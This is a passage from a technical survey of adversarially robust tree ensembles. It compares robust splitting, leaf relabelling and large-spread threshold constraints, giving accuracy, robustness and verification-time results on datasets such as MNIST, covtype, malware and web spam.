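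Robust splitting chooses each test for the examples at one node, without accounting for what the other branches do with the same examples. Andriushchenko and Hein note that a tree grown this way can raise the robust loss even though every split seemed good when it was chosen, so they prune each tree after growing it, using the loss over the whole tree.

Another remedy is Vos and Verwer's relabelling method, which keeps all the tests of a finished tree and changes only the classes that its leaves predict. It chooses these classes together to make as many training examples as possible robust. The earlier tree of depth 10 is right except in 20 narrow leaves, which make 40% of the line fragile to perturbations of 0.01. Giving those leaves the same class as their neighbours would remove all of that fragility without changing the tree's depth or thresholds. However, the tree would no longer fit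 the training examples, perhaps mislabelled ones, that produced those leaves. The harm in this example comes from the labels that depth made possible, and the thresholds are harmless when the leaves on both sides predict the same class.

### More robust trees help on some data and hurt on others

Chen and colleagues measured their robust boosted models after different numbers of rounds, as they did for the ordinary ones. The table compares the smallest and largest models. In the last column, every misclassified input again counts as a change of zero.

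| Dataset | Trees | Accuracy | Average change needed | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 to 200 | 96% to 98% | 0.330 to 0.373 | 0.318 to 0.366 |
| Covtype | 20 to 200 | 78% to 89% | 0.125 to 0.073 | 0.097 to 0.065 |
| Cod-rna | 20 to 200 | 81% to 93% | 0.077 to 0.058 | 0.062 to 0.054 |
| Sensorless | 3 to 30 | 83% to 98% | 0.037 to 0.035 | 0.031 to 0.034 |

On web spam, the average change needed stayed at about 0.049 between 10 and 100 trees. On MNIST, covtype and cod-rna, the average moved in the same direction as under ordinary training, but the fall on covtype was much steeper and remained large after the correction for accuracy. One possible reason is that the first robust trees use a few coarse features that an attacker can hardly affect, and later trees correct the remaining errors with tests that are easier to cross. These figures come from an attack that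 overestimates the change needed. On cod-rna with 80 trees, it gave an average of 0.062 when the exact average was 0.054, so the corrected fall on that dataset is no larger than the attack's error.

Fooling the first 20 robust trees on MNIST takes an average input change of 0.330, compared with 0.072 for 200 ordinary trees. Even on covtype, the robust model after 200 rounds is slightly harder to fool than the ordinary model after 20. The number of trees matters in some cases, but usually less than the method used to choose their tests.

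Exact results support the finding that the best number of trees differs between datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein trained depth-4 models with Chen and colleagues' method on eight tasks and chose the number of boosting rounds that gave the lowest exact robust error on validation data. The best number was 1,000 for both pairs of digits but only 5 to 20 for the other six tasks. With Andriushchenko and Hein's own method, the best number ranged from 9 to 148, and the digits needed far fewer trees than with Chen and colleagues' method. The two methods used different losses, learning rates and limits on leaf scores, so even a single dataset has no one best number of robust trees.

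The round in which robust training begins also matters, because a boosted model keeps all its trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph trained a boosted model on attacked examples, and it became less robust under three of the four norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees may be the cause, since the training produced new attacked examples in every round and only the later trees could learn from them. Robust splitting avoids this problem because it applies from the first tree.

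Robust splitting also works for forests, whose trees don't correct earlier ones. On the digits 2 and 6, it raised the exact average change needed to fool a forest of 1,000 trees from 0.121 to 0.341. The figure for a robustly trained boosted model of the same size was 0.315, so robust training removed most of the forest's advantage. The robust models had depth 6 instead of 4. Chen and colleagues sometimes had to use deeper trees to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary training, since a split that is hard to attack may separate the classes less well.

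### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, restrict the whole ensemble. In what they call a large-spread ensemble, whenever two trees test the same feature, their thresholds for it must be more than 2·epsilon apart. An attacker can move a feature by epsilon in either direction, so the values within reach span 2·epsilon and can include thresholds from at most one tree.

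The restriction makes verification fast because changes that fool different trees alter different features, so an attacker can make them all at once. For a majority vote under the l-infinity norm, it is enough to check each tree separately and count how many an attacker can make wrong. The input is robust if that count is less than half the trees. Adding up each tree's worst case gives the exact answer here, though it is usually too cautious. On MNIST with 101 trees, verifying the whole test set took 129 seconds. Ranzato and Zanella's tool Silva took four hours on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images unresolved.

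As the forest grows, a smaller share of its trees can test any one feature. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 0.015, at most 34 trees can test it, so at least 67 trees in a forest of 101 cannot. With an epsilon of 0.3, at most two trees can. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary forests broke this condition, because the trees shared important features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm therefore grows extra trees, picks those with the fewest conflicts and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts.

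The table compares forests of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 4 to forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Each cell gives accuracy followed by robustness, for the largest perturbation tested on that dataset. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and the clothing task is to tell T-shirts from dresses.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Ordinary, small | Ordinary, large | Large-spread, small | Large-spread, large |
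|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.015 | 93%, 60% | 96%, 50–52% | 91%, 88% | 92%, 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 97%, 64% | 99%, 62–72% | 97%, 83% | 99%, 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 88%, 83% | 98%, 78% | 88%, 85% | 88%, 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 90%, 78% | 94%, 81% | 89%, 85% | 85%, 82% |

The larger ordinary forests were less robust on the clothing and malware data. With separated thresholds, the larger forests were more robust on every dataset except web spam, most clearly on the digits. The number of trees and the depth changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

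Separating the thresholds limited the accuracy gained from larger forests. On REWEMA, increasing the size of an ordinary forest raised its accuracy from 88% to 98%, but a large-spread forest became no more accurate as it grew. On web spam, the larger large-spread forest was less accurate than the small one. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forests relied on different features. On REWEMA they gave more weight to categorical features, and on web spam they gave less weight to features whose values cluster near zero. Small perturbations rarely move a categorical or widely scattered feature across a threshold, so the extra robustness probably comes from the choice of features as well as the distance between thresholds.

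Training also gets slower as trees are added, because each new tree has to fit around the thresholds of all the others. At depth 6, forests of up to 75 trees took at most 150 seconds to train, but the slowest forest of 101 trees, trained on web spam, took about half an hour. At depth 5, forests of 101 trees took at most about two minutes.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the large-spread idea to boosting. Once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees can't use any other threshold on that feature too close to it. Each tree leaves fewer options for the next, and eventually the algorithm may be unable to build another one. Even so, the large-spread models were as accurate as ordinary boosted models under the l-infinity norm on all three datasets tested.

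The large-spread models may also have been more robust, but this is less certain because the verifier often ran out of time on the ordinary models. For clothing images and perturbations of 0.015, the ordinary model's robustness was somewhere between 47% and 89%, and the large-spread model's was 88%. For the digits 2 and 6 and perturbations of 0.03, the large-spread model was more robust, at 97% compared with at most 95% for the ordinary model.

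In a few tests with other norms, the large-spread boosted models were less robust than the ordinary ones. On the clothing images, under L1 changes of total size 0.15, their robustness was 66%, compared with 72% for the ordinary models. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread models being noticeably smaller. If so, extra boosted trees can help, but the models also differ in where their thresholds lie, and no test separates the two explanations.

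### When an ordinary forest is nearly enough

Gerlach and colleagues compared several robust training methods, tuning the settings of each. Forests built with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' robust splitting clearly performed best for their training time, both with and without an attack. Treant mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets.

How much robust training can improve accuracy under attack depends on how much accuracy a well-tuned ordinary forest loses to the attack. Based on the earlier results for ordinary forests, robust training could add at most one point on Adult, three on German Credit, 17 on malware prediction and 67 on payment fraud, unless it also improved accuracy on unperturbed data. Gerlach and colleagues chose small perturbations, and larger ones would leave more room for improvement.

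Gerlach and colleagues also found that methods that gave good results with little training time usually produced models that took long to verify. They verified models repeatedly while tuning them, so a method that trains quickly can still be slow overall. Searching for a suitable epsilon with far fewer trees can save time, as long as the trees are about as deep as those in the final model, because the number of trees had little effect on the result.
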